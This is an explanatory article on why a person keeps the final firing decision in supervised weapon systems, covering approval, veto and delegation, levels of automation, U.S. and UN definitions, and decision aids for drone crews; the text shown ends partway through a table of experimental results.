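# Human supervisory control of lethal weapon release: why a person keeps the final firing decision and how automation supports it

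## What a weapon release involves and who takes part

In human supervisory control of weapon release, automation does the continuous work of an attack, such as flying the aircraft and following the target, while a person decides whether to fire the weapon. Weapon release is the act after which a weapon leaves its carrier or begins its attack, and the decision to release it is the final firing decision. Crews of armed drones and soldiers who operate some air-defence missiles work this way. Depending on the system, the person may approve each shot, hold a veto over it, or delegate the choice to the machine.

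A typical case is a remotely piloted aircraft circling above a road. The autopilot holds the aircraft in its orbit. The camera has locked on to a vehicle and turns automatically to follow it, and a laser-guided missile hangs under the wing, ready to fire. The crew may be thousands of miles away. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet on an American aircraft of this type, describes a standard arrangement in which people based in the continental United States run the whole mission over a long-distance data link. The crew has watched the vehicle for two hours and now has to decide whether to fire at it.

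The machine already does most of what leads up to the shot, so why does a person still make the final decision to fire? Supporters of this arrangement usually claim that a person will catch mistakes a machine would miss and that someone will be accountable for the result. A second question is whether those claims are true.

### The engagement, step by step

An engagement is the whole sequence from finding a target to assessing the result of the attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For planned targets, staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing the daily order that sends aircraft against them. For a target nobody knew about the day before, such as a vehicle on a road, the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes.

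A person or a sensor first picks out a candidate target, such as a vehicle that meets criteria the commander set beforehand. The crew then turns the camera on it to fix its position and establish what it is. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what the people in it intend. Unlike a fighter jet, an ordinary pickup truck can hardly be judged by its type, so the crew has to reason from where it has been and how its occupants behave.

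NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that an object is a valid military objective. If staff are unsure about an object that civilians normally use, they should presume that it is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation against this rule, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allied crews watching the same ambiguous truck could therefore be under different rules about what to presume.

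Tracking keeps the identification attached to the right object. If the truck passes under a bridge and the camera picks up a similar one on the far side, what the crew knew about the first truck does not apply to the second. Under the Air Force doctrine, a crew that loses track of the target may have to fix it again, and possibly find it again.

People make the decision in the step that the doctrine calls "target". Staff check the truck's surroundings against the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire), the law of war and the list of places that nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps, but it can be much shorter when the aircraft that found the target is itself armed, because the U.S. Air Force accepts that such an aircraft may complete the targeting and engagement steps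 without lengthy coordination and approval. A strike by an armed drone may therefore need the fewest people to agree, although people often cite the drone as the model of patient and deliberate killing. The Air Force warns in the same doctrine that compressing the decision raises the risk of error.

*Cleared hot*, an article from Creech Air Force Base, a Nevada base that is home to many drone crews, briefly describes the release itself. A controller on the ground, who directs aircraft attacking near friendly troops, confirms the target and clears the crew to attack. The crew runs through its checklists. The pilot squeezes the trigger, and the sensor operator, who works the camera, keeps the laser on the target while the missile flies towards it. The article is public-relations writing, so it is better evidence for the order of events than for how well crews perform under pressure.

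The next step is to assess the attack's effects. A first report of physical damage may be ready within an hour or two of the information arriving, while a full judgement of the effect on the enemy's wider system normally takes weeks or months. NATO also requires a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Establishing who was in a truck may be much harder than seeing the damage to it, which is easily visible from above.

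### Four acts that people often confuse

A weapon release involves four separate acts, but press reports and official statements use phrases such as "ordered the strike" and "pulled the trigger" as if they meant the same thing.

| Act | What it changes | Who does it in the example | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising the attack | The crew gains permission to fire, within limits | The commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the power | Yes, until release |
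| Arming the weapon | The missile goes from a safe state to one in which it can fire | The crew | Yes, until release |
| Releasing the weapon | The missile leaves the aircraft | The pilot | No |
| Calling off the attack after release | The missile misses the target on purpose | The crew member guiding it | Only in the sense that the crew may have time to guide it back |

Authorisation can come hours before release. In that time, cloud can cover the road, a bus can pull up beside the truck, or the crew can lose track of the target. A claim that "a human decided" may therefore refer only to the earlier authorisation. A general who approved attacks on a class of vehicles in the morning did not make the final decision to fire on this vehicle in the afternoon.

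Arming a weapon does not commit anyone to firing it. In the example, the missile has been ready for two hours and may well return to base unused. In a narrower sense, arming is the point at which a warhead becomes able to explode, which on many missiles happens only after the weapon has flown clear of the aircraft. Both kinds of arming depend on interlocks, safeguards that block the next step until set conditions are met.

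A crew can call off an attack before release simply by not firing. Their options after release depend on the weapon. Nobody can recall an unguided bomb. A laser-guided missile follows the laser spot, so the crew keeps some influence over where it lands but cannot stop it from landing. In the Creech article, the countdown to impact starts at ten. Operators have more scope to redirect long-range missiles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants had to choose, under time pressure, which of several missiles to redirect towards a target. They often picked one that was good enough rather than the best available.

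### Who decides what

The operator is the person at the controls who approves, stops or carries out the release. On a drone, a small crew shares this job. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission. Air Force Reserve Command says that the sensor operator runs the camera, a mission coordinator passes on live intelligence about terrain, weather and threats, and a group of analysts supports the crew from elsewhere. Forces News, a British military news service, similarly reports that several people, including a data analyst, take part in a decision to fire from a Royal Air Force Reaper.

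The commander authorises the attack and sets its limits, a power NATO calls target engagement authority. A pilot who "commands the mission" is not the commander in this sense. A commander who holds this authority may delegate it to subordinates if the operation plan permits, after weighing the kind of target, the risk and the likely harm to bystanders.

Who holds the authority depends on how the target was found. If the truck had been on the day's planned list, the American air commander would normally have passed the authority to the crew along with the mission. Because it appeared unexpectedly, the authority should belong to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew, and the crew may need clearance from a controller close to the scene. Some sensitive targets need approval from someone senior to the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the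 services in the operation. The U.S. Air Force also lets a command centre give a crew conditional authority, which allows release only if the crew first confirms certain facts. The commander then makes part of the decision in advance, in general terms, and the operator judges whether what the camera shows meets the conditions.

The legal adviser, called a judge advocate in American forces, gives advice but does not approve the release or fire the weapon. A legal adviser, along with operations and intelligence staff, supports the board that validates NATO's planned targets. NATO also requires a legal assessment before any engagement. It covers whether the attack is militarily necessary, whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate to the military gain, and what precautions the attackers can take.

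No board has met about the truck. Lawyers had most of their influence earlier, through the rules of engagement they helped draft, although an adviser in the operations centre may still have time to give an opinion. The American doctrine treats compliance with those rules as a responsibility shared by the commander's staff, subordinate headquarters and aircrew. Sharing it gives several people a chance to notice an error, but also makes it harder to name the person who should have noticed. The pilot's role differs from the others' because the pilot acts last and can still hold fire after everyone else has agreed.

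### What supervisory control means

The idea of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), he was studying long-range space flight, where signals take minutes or hours to arrive, so nobody on the ground can steer a craft from moment to moment. He proposed that people on the ground set the goals while a computer on board works out the movements. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined the same division of control for remotely controlled machines under the sea.

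Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator to a manager with a staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The paper defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It measures the state of the world, acts, measures again and corrects, with only occasional adjustment from the person. The autopilot in the example does this whenever wind pushes the aircraft off its circle. In the looser sense, the computer may only combine data into a display, or turn a command into detailed steps without checking the result. The two can look alike to the operator, who sees and acts through the computer either way.

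Under manual control, a person makes every correction; an aircraft, for example, drifts off course if the pilot lets go of the controls. Under fully automatic control, nobody adjusts the goals or steps in while the machine runs. Supervisory control covers the wide range between the two, and Hawley and colleagues treat everything from manual to fully automatic control as a continuum. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy's volume is a lift operator who usually lets the doors work on their own but presses a button to reverse them when he sees a passenger coming.

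Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions. A drone crew, for example, plans the flight, instructs the autopilot and the camera, monitors what they do, intervenes when the camera jumps to the wrong truck, and learns from the flight. In a later statement for HFES, the professional society for human factors researchers, Sheridan adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, and says that some combination of people and automatic machines works better than either alone.

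The firing decision does not fit this scheme very well. Sheridan's cycle suits processes such as power generation or undersea work, where a supervisor can often give an instruction, watch the effect and adjust. A missile release allows almost no adjustment, and whatever the crew learns from it comes too late to help the people in the truck. The claim that people and machines do better together is about performance, so it does not settle which of them should make the final decision. Much of the case for a human decision rests on law and morality.

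Workload is how much of a person's limited attention and time a task takes. According to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a drone operator's workload is low while the drone cruises or loiters and rises significantly during an attack. Attacks are rare, at least for British Reapers, which Forces News reports launched more than 1,500 weapons in more than 155,000 flying hours, or roughly one for every hundred hours.

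Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next, a definition Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Mica Endsley. For the crew above the road, this means seeing that the truck has slowed, understanding that it is pulling into a market, and expecting people to be standing around it by the time a missile could arrive.

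## Approval, veto and delegation

The three arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under approval, the weapon fires only if a person says yes, so an operator who is distracted or still thinking prevents the shot. Under veto, the weapon fires unless a person says no in time, so the same operator would fail to stop it. Under delegation, the machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each one, so a given shot doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

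Suppose software on an aircraft has marked a truck on the road below as a target. Under approval, the software prompts the pilot, and the missile launches only if the pilot accepts. Under veto, the screen shows a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, and the missile launches at zero unless the pilot presses stop. Under delegation, a commander has sent the aircraft to attack any vehicle of a certain description on that road before dusk, and the crew may learn about this truck only after the attack.

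Military writers usually call approval "human in the loop", veto "human on the loop" and delegation "human out of the loop", where the loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Engineers also call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". The loop phrases are easy to misuse because a military operation contains many decisions, and "in the loop" is unclear unless the writer specifies which of them the person makes. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), separate the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it and the use of a particular weapon.

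People who delegate target selection to drones can still decide where the drones attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. People chose the area and the drones identified the targets inside it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area. This account comes from a manufacturer with a commercial interest in making the drones sound capable. If it is accurate, whoever chose the area decided that anyone in it could die, without individually selecting the soldiers who were killed.

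### The ten levels of automation

In their 1978 report on undersea machines, Sheridan and Verplank set out a finer scale with ten levels. Their table ran to three pages, and later writers usually condense it to something like this:

| Level | What the computer does | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
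| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the person | The computer has already acted |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks | The computer has already acted |
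| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for a report | The computer has already acted |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The computer has already acted |

Level 5 is approval. Level 6 is veto, and it is the first level at which the system acts if the person does nothing. The two might look almost identical on a screen, with the same picture of the truck and the same two buttons. Levels 7 to 10 are all forms of delegation and differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards.

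A single level of automation rarely describes a whole weapon system. A drone's autopilot corrects its course without human approval, which puts flying at level 7 or above, while missile release on the same aircraft may be at level 4 or 5. The description "highly automated" could therefore fit the drone's flying without fitting its missile release.

The scale also does not show which level is best. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the list gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but that was never the purpose of the 1978 report. An argument that weapons should stop at level 5 therefore needs other support.

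### What a missed prompt costs

Suppose a system sends an operator 200 prompts, 180 for valid targets and 20 for wrong ones. If the operator misses 5% of each kind, 9 of the 10 missed prompts are for valid targets and 1 is for a wrong one.

If the operator's attention lapses while the software proposes 10 shots, 9 of them valid and 1 at a wrong target, the system fires none of them under approval but fires all 10 without review under veto.

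If the operator judges the other 190 prompts perfectly, which is a generous assumption, approval produces 171 attacks on valid targets and none on wrong ones. Veto produces 180 valid attacks and 1 wrong one. Delegation, in which nobody reviews the targets, produces 180 valid attacks and 20 wrong ones. Moving from approval to veto therefore adds 9 valid attacks and 1 wrong one, while moving from veto to delegation adds 19 wrong attacks and no valid ones. Delegation would look better if the operator also rejected some valid targets by mistake.

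Suppose the software issues N prompts, of which a share e are wrong, and the operator misses a share m. Approval then loses N × m × (1 − e) valid attacks, while veto causes N × m × e wrong ones. The ratio of lost valid attacks to wrong attacks is (1 − e) to e, which is 9 to 1 in the example and would be 99 to 1 if the software were wrong only 1% of the time. In the example, veto is better only if a wrong attack is less than nine times as bad as a missed valid one. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile might well accept that trade. It is much harder to defend for the truck on the road, because the crew may get another chance at a missed target but cannot undo killing the wrong people.

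Veto could be worse than this sum suggests, because the operator may miss prompts in the same busy moments that confuse the software. If half of the 10 missed prompts were for wrong targets, veto would allow five valid attacks that approval would have stopped, but also five wrong ones. In the extreme case, if jamming breaks the link and the operator misses all 200 prompts, approval produces no shots, while veto produces the same 20 wrong attacks as delegation.

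### The American definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous system is an autonomous system designed so that operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

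The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons to "on the loop" and autonomous weapons to "out of the loop". According to the primer, these categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on the technology's sophistication. A crude weapon can therefore be autonomous, and one full of modern AI can be only semi-autonomous.

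The directive's categories don't exactly match approval, veto and delegation. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons in the directive, so a weapon under human veto already counts as autonomous. In public debate, many people who say "autonomous" probably mean a machine that nobody is watching.

The semi-autonomous category also requires less human control than approval does. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon control the timing of the shot as long as the operator controls which targets it may attack. A crew could select the truck, and the machine could release the missile a minute later because the angle had improved, even though a bus had since pulled up alongside. A person would have chosen the target, but nobody would have checked the road and decided to fire at that moment.

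The operator may also select a group. The directive's examples of a "specific target group" include a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular flotilla of ships, but it rules out a general class, such as a model of tank. An order to attack any tank of a given model is therefore incompatible with a semi-autonomous weapon.

The directive excludes some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and munitions that the operator guides manually. It gives laser-guided weapons as an example of the last group. The missile above the road is laser-guided, so the directive does not cover it, even though its release is a textbook case of approval.

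These definitions date from January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A revised text may define the terms differently.

### The dispute over the categories

While the Pentagon was working on that update, Tan (2026) argued in the Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people conflate the categories and apply them inconsistently to real weapons, including the American Switchblade 600, the Israeli Harpy, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian V2U. He recommended that the Pentagon keep the definitions but explain how they apply to weapons now in use.

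Tan's best example concerns what counts as a specific target group. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan concludes only that it is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks in the area. One could argue that they may, because the commander chose those tanks and they remain chosen wherever they go. But unless something has tracked each tank without a break, the drones cannot tell it from another of the same model. They are then in effect attacking a type of tank within an area, and under the directive a type is not a specific group. Tan adds that it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack could be held responsible if the swarm then broke the law.

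Sources use the loop phrases less consistently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, while the Congressional Research Service's primer equates it with supervised autonomous ones. One of the entry's on-the-loop examples is a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has selected. This rifle fits the directive's description of a semi-autonomous weapon, which the primer puts in the loop. The entry also places the U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop because people, although they may intervene, can hardly keep up with these weapons.

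The term "fully autonomous" is also used inconsistently. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, finds a target and chooses how to strike by itself. A few pages later, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if the second uses a weaker definition of autonomy than the first.

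Officials add to the confusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) reports a defence official's claim that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) had already pointed out that the directive contains no such requirement. The requirement would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the directive, which defines a category of weapons that need no further human intervention and sets out how officials may approve them.

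In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They treat autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. This is sensible for most purposes, since weapons vary in how large an area they search and how many kinds of target they may attack. But whether a weapon fires when nobody responds is a yes-or-no question that an inspector could test, and treating everything as a matter of degree risks losing the one distinction that is easy to check.

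Analysts also disagree about what counts as part of a weapon system. Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper, want the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. Their proposed definition would exclude a program that only nominates targets for a person to accept. Yet they also write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall under the directive, which would include that program. Horowitz and Kahn say that nomination software is not a weapon system, because people still decide whether to pass its suggestions to weapon operators.

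In September 2026, a United Nations group of government experts agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, as Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). That wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The group's chair maintained that "operating together" means the same thing. Sari doubts this and warns that a sensor or an analysis program might now count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed into an attack.

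### Hard cases

It is often more useful to ask when a person last had to make a decision, and how precisely that decision identified the target, than to argue over whether to call the arrangement approval, veto or delegation. A later chance to intervene is different from a required decision, because the attack goes ahead if no one intervenes.

| Weapon | Last decision a person must make | How specific it is | Later chance to stop it | Arrangement |
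|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Launch, seconds or minutes before impact | One object | Usually none | Approval |
| Loitering munition with an abort link | Launch, perhaps hours before impact | An area and a type of target | Yes, if someone is watching and the link holds | Veto |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its link | Choosing the target, or launch if nobody had chosen one | One object, or an area and a type | None once the link fails | Approval or delegation |
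| Missile-defence gun on automatic | Switching it to automatic | A stretch of sky and a kind of incoming object | Yes, but often too late for the first shot | Veto in form, close to delegation in practice |
| Landmine | Laying it, perhaps years before it explodes | A patch of ground | None, short of removing the mine | Delegation |

A homing missile that locks on to its target before launch raises few problems, since the operator has chosen the target and the missile only follows it. Some missiles lock on after launch, when nobody can confirm what the seeker has found. The U.S. Department of Defense still counts these as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how crews use the missile. A crew has selected a target if it fires at a lone ship in open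 sea, but not if it fires the same missile into a busy strait without trying to keep other ships out of the seeker's view.

Long-range anti-ship missiles are harder to classify. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one, the LRASM, as able to select specific targets among groups of ships, and classes it with weapons that make the final choice within limits people have already set. If the operator has picked out a particular flotilla, the missile would seem to be semi-autonomous under the American definition. Both descriptions are accurate, because the missile selects the ship from a flotilla that a person chose.

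A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target. If it attacks any radar it detects there, the operator chose the area and the class of target before launch, and a link for aborting attacks adds a veto over each one. If the operator uses the same link to pick each target on a video feed, the arrangement is approval. Even a full technical description of the munition would not show which arrangement is in use. The quality of the link also matters, because the US definition of a supervised system requires that operators be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

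Wood and colleagues treat drones that lose their link as a separate kind of "last mile" autonomy, in which the machine takes over only if communications fail. Ukrainian firms sell modules that do this to counter Russian jamming. If the operator had already locked the drone on to a truck, it then behaves like a homing missile, and a person has still chosen the specific target. If the link fails while the drone is still searching and it goes on to pick a target, nobody has chosen that target, and approval has become delegation in mid-flight. The enemy's jamming determines when this happens. Even when the drone is already locked on, the operator can no longer call off the attack if the truck drives into a market.

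Ships have carried automatic defence guns since the 1980s. Horowitz and Kahn note in the Council on Foreign Relations article that these guns can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. In manual mode, such a gun may wait for approval. In automatic mode, a sailor at the console formally holds a veto, but the gun may well fire before the sailor has understood what is on the screen. The veto is more useful over a longer period, because the sailor can still stop the gun after a first mistake. An officer's order to turn on automatic mode, given before any target has appeared, mostly determines what the gun shoots at.

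**Landmines.** Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon depends on what "select" means. A mine attacks without further human intervention, often long after the person who laid it has left. But the directive defines target selection as identifying a target, and a pressure fuse does not identify anything, since it responds in the same way to a soldier, a farmer or a cow. The directive does not cover mines, so it does not settle the question. A mine is about as far from human approval as a weapon can get, because the last human decision may have been made decades earlier and specified only a place.

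## What the automation does while the person decides

While an aircraft's crew decides whether to fire on a truck, automation keeps the aircraft in its orbit, the camera pointed at the truck and the missile ready. It does this mostly by making many small corrections every second, which no crew could keep up by hand for two hours. In making that single decision, the crew depends on the automation for nearly everything it can see of the truck.

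### The work before release

The autopilot holds the orbit, but the pilot has to choose it, and a poor choice may put a building between the camera and the truck. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, notes that automatic height control frees a pilot for other critical tasks, such as weapon release, but the pilot must still check that the automation is working.

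A motorised mount keeps the camera pointing at the truck as the aircraft circles. The crew chooses where to point the camera and how far to zoom in, and the mount holds that view steady even if it is badly chosen. Zooming in shows the truck in more detail but hides the street around it.

Tracking software uses the truck's recent movement to estimate where it will appear in the next video frame, looks for a matching shape nearby and updates the estimate. If trees hide a truck moving at 15 metres a second for four seconds, the software will look for it about 60 metres further on, although the driver may have braked or turned off. The longer the truck is hidden, the wider the software has to search and the more likely it is to pick up a different vehicle. A steady box on the screen shows only that the software is following something, so the crew has to check that it is still the same truck.

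Other software calculates whether the missile can reach the truck, using the distance, the aircraft's height and speed, and the truck's movement. The truck might stay within reach for the whole two hours without the crew having any reason to fire.

Software may also recommend which weapon to use. A drone that carries one kind of missile offers little choice, but a commander with several armed aircraft may have real options. For example, a smaller warhead may spare people beside the road but fail to stop a truck. Whoever wrote the software's rules has already decided how to weigh the risk to those people against the chance of stopping the truck, and the crew may not know what that decision was.

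Finally, software checks the missile, the laser and the data link, and alerts the crew to any fault. A "ready" light means only that the equipment works. It would stay on if a school bus pulled up beside the truck, because these checks don't cover civilians near the target.

None of these functions strictly needs modern AI, and autopilots worked for decades without it. But Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that militaries worldwide already use AI in surveillance, targeting and decision support. AI probably makes the most difference in recognising objects and proposing actions, where mistakes are harder to notice. An operator can see on the map within seconds that an aircraft has drifted out of its orbit, but a label that wrongly marks a farm truck as military looks the same as a correct one.

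### Four stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how much of the work a machine does, but not which part. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set a different level of automation for each stage.

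| Stage | What the machine does above the road | What people do | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Holds the orbit and keeps the camera on the truck | Choose where to look | High |
| Analysing it | Follows the truck and calculates whether the missile can reach it | Work out who is in the truck and what they are doing | High for measurement, low for meaning |
| Choosing | Proposes a weapon, if there is a choice | Decide whether to attack | Low to moderate |
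| Acting | Carries out the launch sequence after the pilot squeezes the trigger | Release the missile | Low |

Automation could increase greatly in the second and third stages without changing the fourth. Suppose new software recognises the truck as one that insurgents have used, recommends an attack and selects the missile. Automation would then be high in the first three stages and low in the fourth. The pilot would still pull the trigger, so an official could truthfully say that a human fires the weapon.

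The final firing decision spans the third stage, choosing whether to fire, and the fourth, squeezing the trigger. If the software has already made a recommendation, the pilot contributes to the choice only by rechecking some of the analysis, for example by watching the video and asking whether this is the same truck. A pilot who skips that check only squeezes the trigger. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, makes pilots more likely to skip it.

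Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each stage by first considering its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. These criteria explain fairly well why crews let an autopilot fly but make the firing decision themselves, since an autopilot can correct its own small errors but a missile strike on the wrong truck can't be undone. But the framework has no rule for weighing one criterion against another, so two careful designers could use it and still disagree about weapon release.

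Low automation in the last stage also gives limited protection against errors in earlier stages. If the tracker has jumped to the wrong truck, the software will correctly calculate that the missile can reach that truck and report that the missile is ready, so the screen will show accurate information about the wrong vehicle. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, describe a related problem called the lumberjack effect, in which failures have more severe consequences at higher levels of automation.

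### Interlocks and the Canadian decision aid

The simplest interlocks are electrical, such as one that disables the trigger until the crew has armed the weapon. More complex ones check whether people have followed the required procedure.

Defence Research and Development Canada, the Canadian military's research agency, built a tool for drone crews called the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement in response to simulated missions that had gone badly. Crew members had lost track of what was happening, and one crew had struck a target without checking for harm to bystanders or following standard procedure. Participants asked for a shared screen showing which permissions they needed and which they already had.

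Hou and colleagues set out ten steps, which begin after the crew has found a person of interest. The crew completes an identification checklist and asks a "tasking authority", who plays the commander's part, for permission to use force. It then plans the attack and estimates the harm to bystanders. When both are done, it reports that it is ready and asks for a second permission, to release the weapon. The crew marks the target with a laser if necessary and fires. Someone must watch the target throughout.

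A coloured board shows everyone which steps are complete, and a single missing step blocks release. If the tasking authority refuses a request, the software returns the checklist with the missing or inadequate items marked. The software also gathers information about the target area, the available aircraft and the rules that apply, and uses it to check the proposed strike. If the strike would break those rules, the software blocks the launch and suggests an alternative to the tasking authority, such as a non-lethal response.

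This design can confirm that the crew filled in the checklist, that the right person gave both permissions, and that the plan doesn't conflict with the rules or with the stored positions of civilians and friendly troops. These checks are useful because people under pressure forget steps, and a crew may believe it has permission when it has only asked for it.

The interlock cannot verify that the crew's entries are true. A crew that has mistaken a farmer for an insurgent will tick the identification box in good faith, and the interlock will accept it. Suppose that in 100 planned attacks, crews forget a step in eight and misidentify the target in another five. A perfect interlock would catch all eight forgotten steps but none of the five misidentifications, because those crews completed every step on the list.

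The stored information may be wrong too. The software can't count people whom no sensor has seen. When the mission changes, the crew may update the rules of engagement by hand, and if they enter the wrong set, a strike could pass every check against rules that don't apply. Even correct entries go out of date. If a bus stops beside the truck, the board may still show the earlier estimate of harm as complete. Software could catch this if it recognised the bus, but otherwise a person watching the road has to notice it.

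A program can calculate how far a blast will reach and how many known people are within that distance, but deciding whether their deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain requires a judgement about the target's value. A rule in the software can only apply a limit that a commander set in advance.

Four countries tested the aid as part of a larger system for controlling many unmanned vehicles at Autonomous Warrior, an exercise held in Australia in November 2018. Seven military experts watched an experienced operator run the system in live trials, then took turns operating it in simulated ones. Pongracic's *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* reports that each simulated trial lasted an hour and included 35 tasks, and lists accuracy in weapon engagements among the measures.

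All seven experts found the aid helpful, and four named it among the three best features of the whole system. One expert praised it because "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission". But Hou and colleagues explain that the exercise was too complex for evaluators to assess each technology separately on the experimental measures. Their evidence about the aid itself comes from questionnaires and debriefings, and they did not compare crews with and without it, so the study does not show that the aid prevents wrongful attacks.

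Hou and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a large Australian military exercise had assessed the model of trust behind the aid only indirectly, and that the model needed further validation. A 2024 newsletter article from IEEE SMC, an engineering society, states that the exercise "validated" the model, but this fits the evidence less well than the 2021 account.

### Hancock's experiment on who should fire

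An interlock leaves the final action to a person. Hancock tested whether pilots perform better when they take that action themselves or when the computer does it. Researchers had rarely compared the two.

Twelve pilots from general and commercial aviation, eleven men and one woman, flew a simulator built into the body of a crop-spraying aircraft. Their experience ranged from just under 100 flying hours to 5,500. Each pilot had to steer along a path drawn on the display while monitoring five lights and four gauges and dealing with targets on the ground. The pilot had to press a key whenever a light or gauge left its normal state, which happened about twice a minute. Targets appeared about once a minute as a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

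Hancock automated only the targeting. In the manual condition, the pilot found the target, identified it, chose the weapon and fired. Under partial automation, the computer did everything except fire, and the pilot checked its work before releasing the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also fired. For real weapons, partial automation would be called approval and full automation would be called delegation.

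Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials, with the two six-minute automated trials in between. Hancock varied which form of automation came first. On the last target of each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon by design. To keep pilots from ignoring the targets under full automation, he warned them that they would have to report how many the computer had destroyed correctly.

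The results were more mixed than he had expected. He had predicted that full automation would improve the pilots' flying and monitoring but raise their workload, because they would feel responsible for shots they could not control.

| Measure | Manual | Pilot releases | Computer releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tracking, according to the text | Worst | Better | Best |
| Average response to a system fault | Not significantly different from either automated condition | 3.28 seconds | 3.81 seconds |
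| Reported workload | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Pilots' targeting accuracy | Near perfect | Near perfect | Not applicable |

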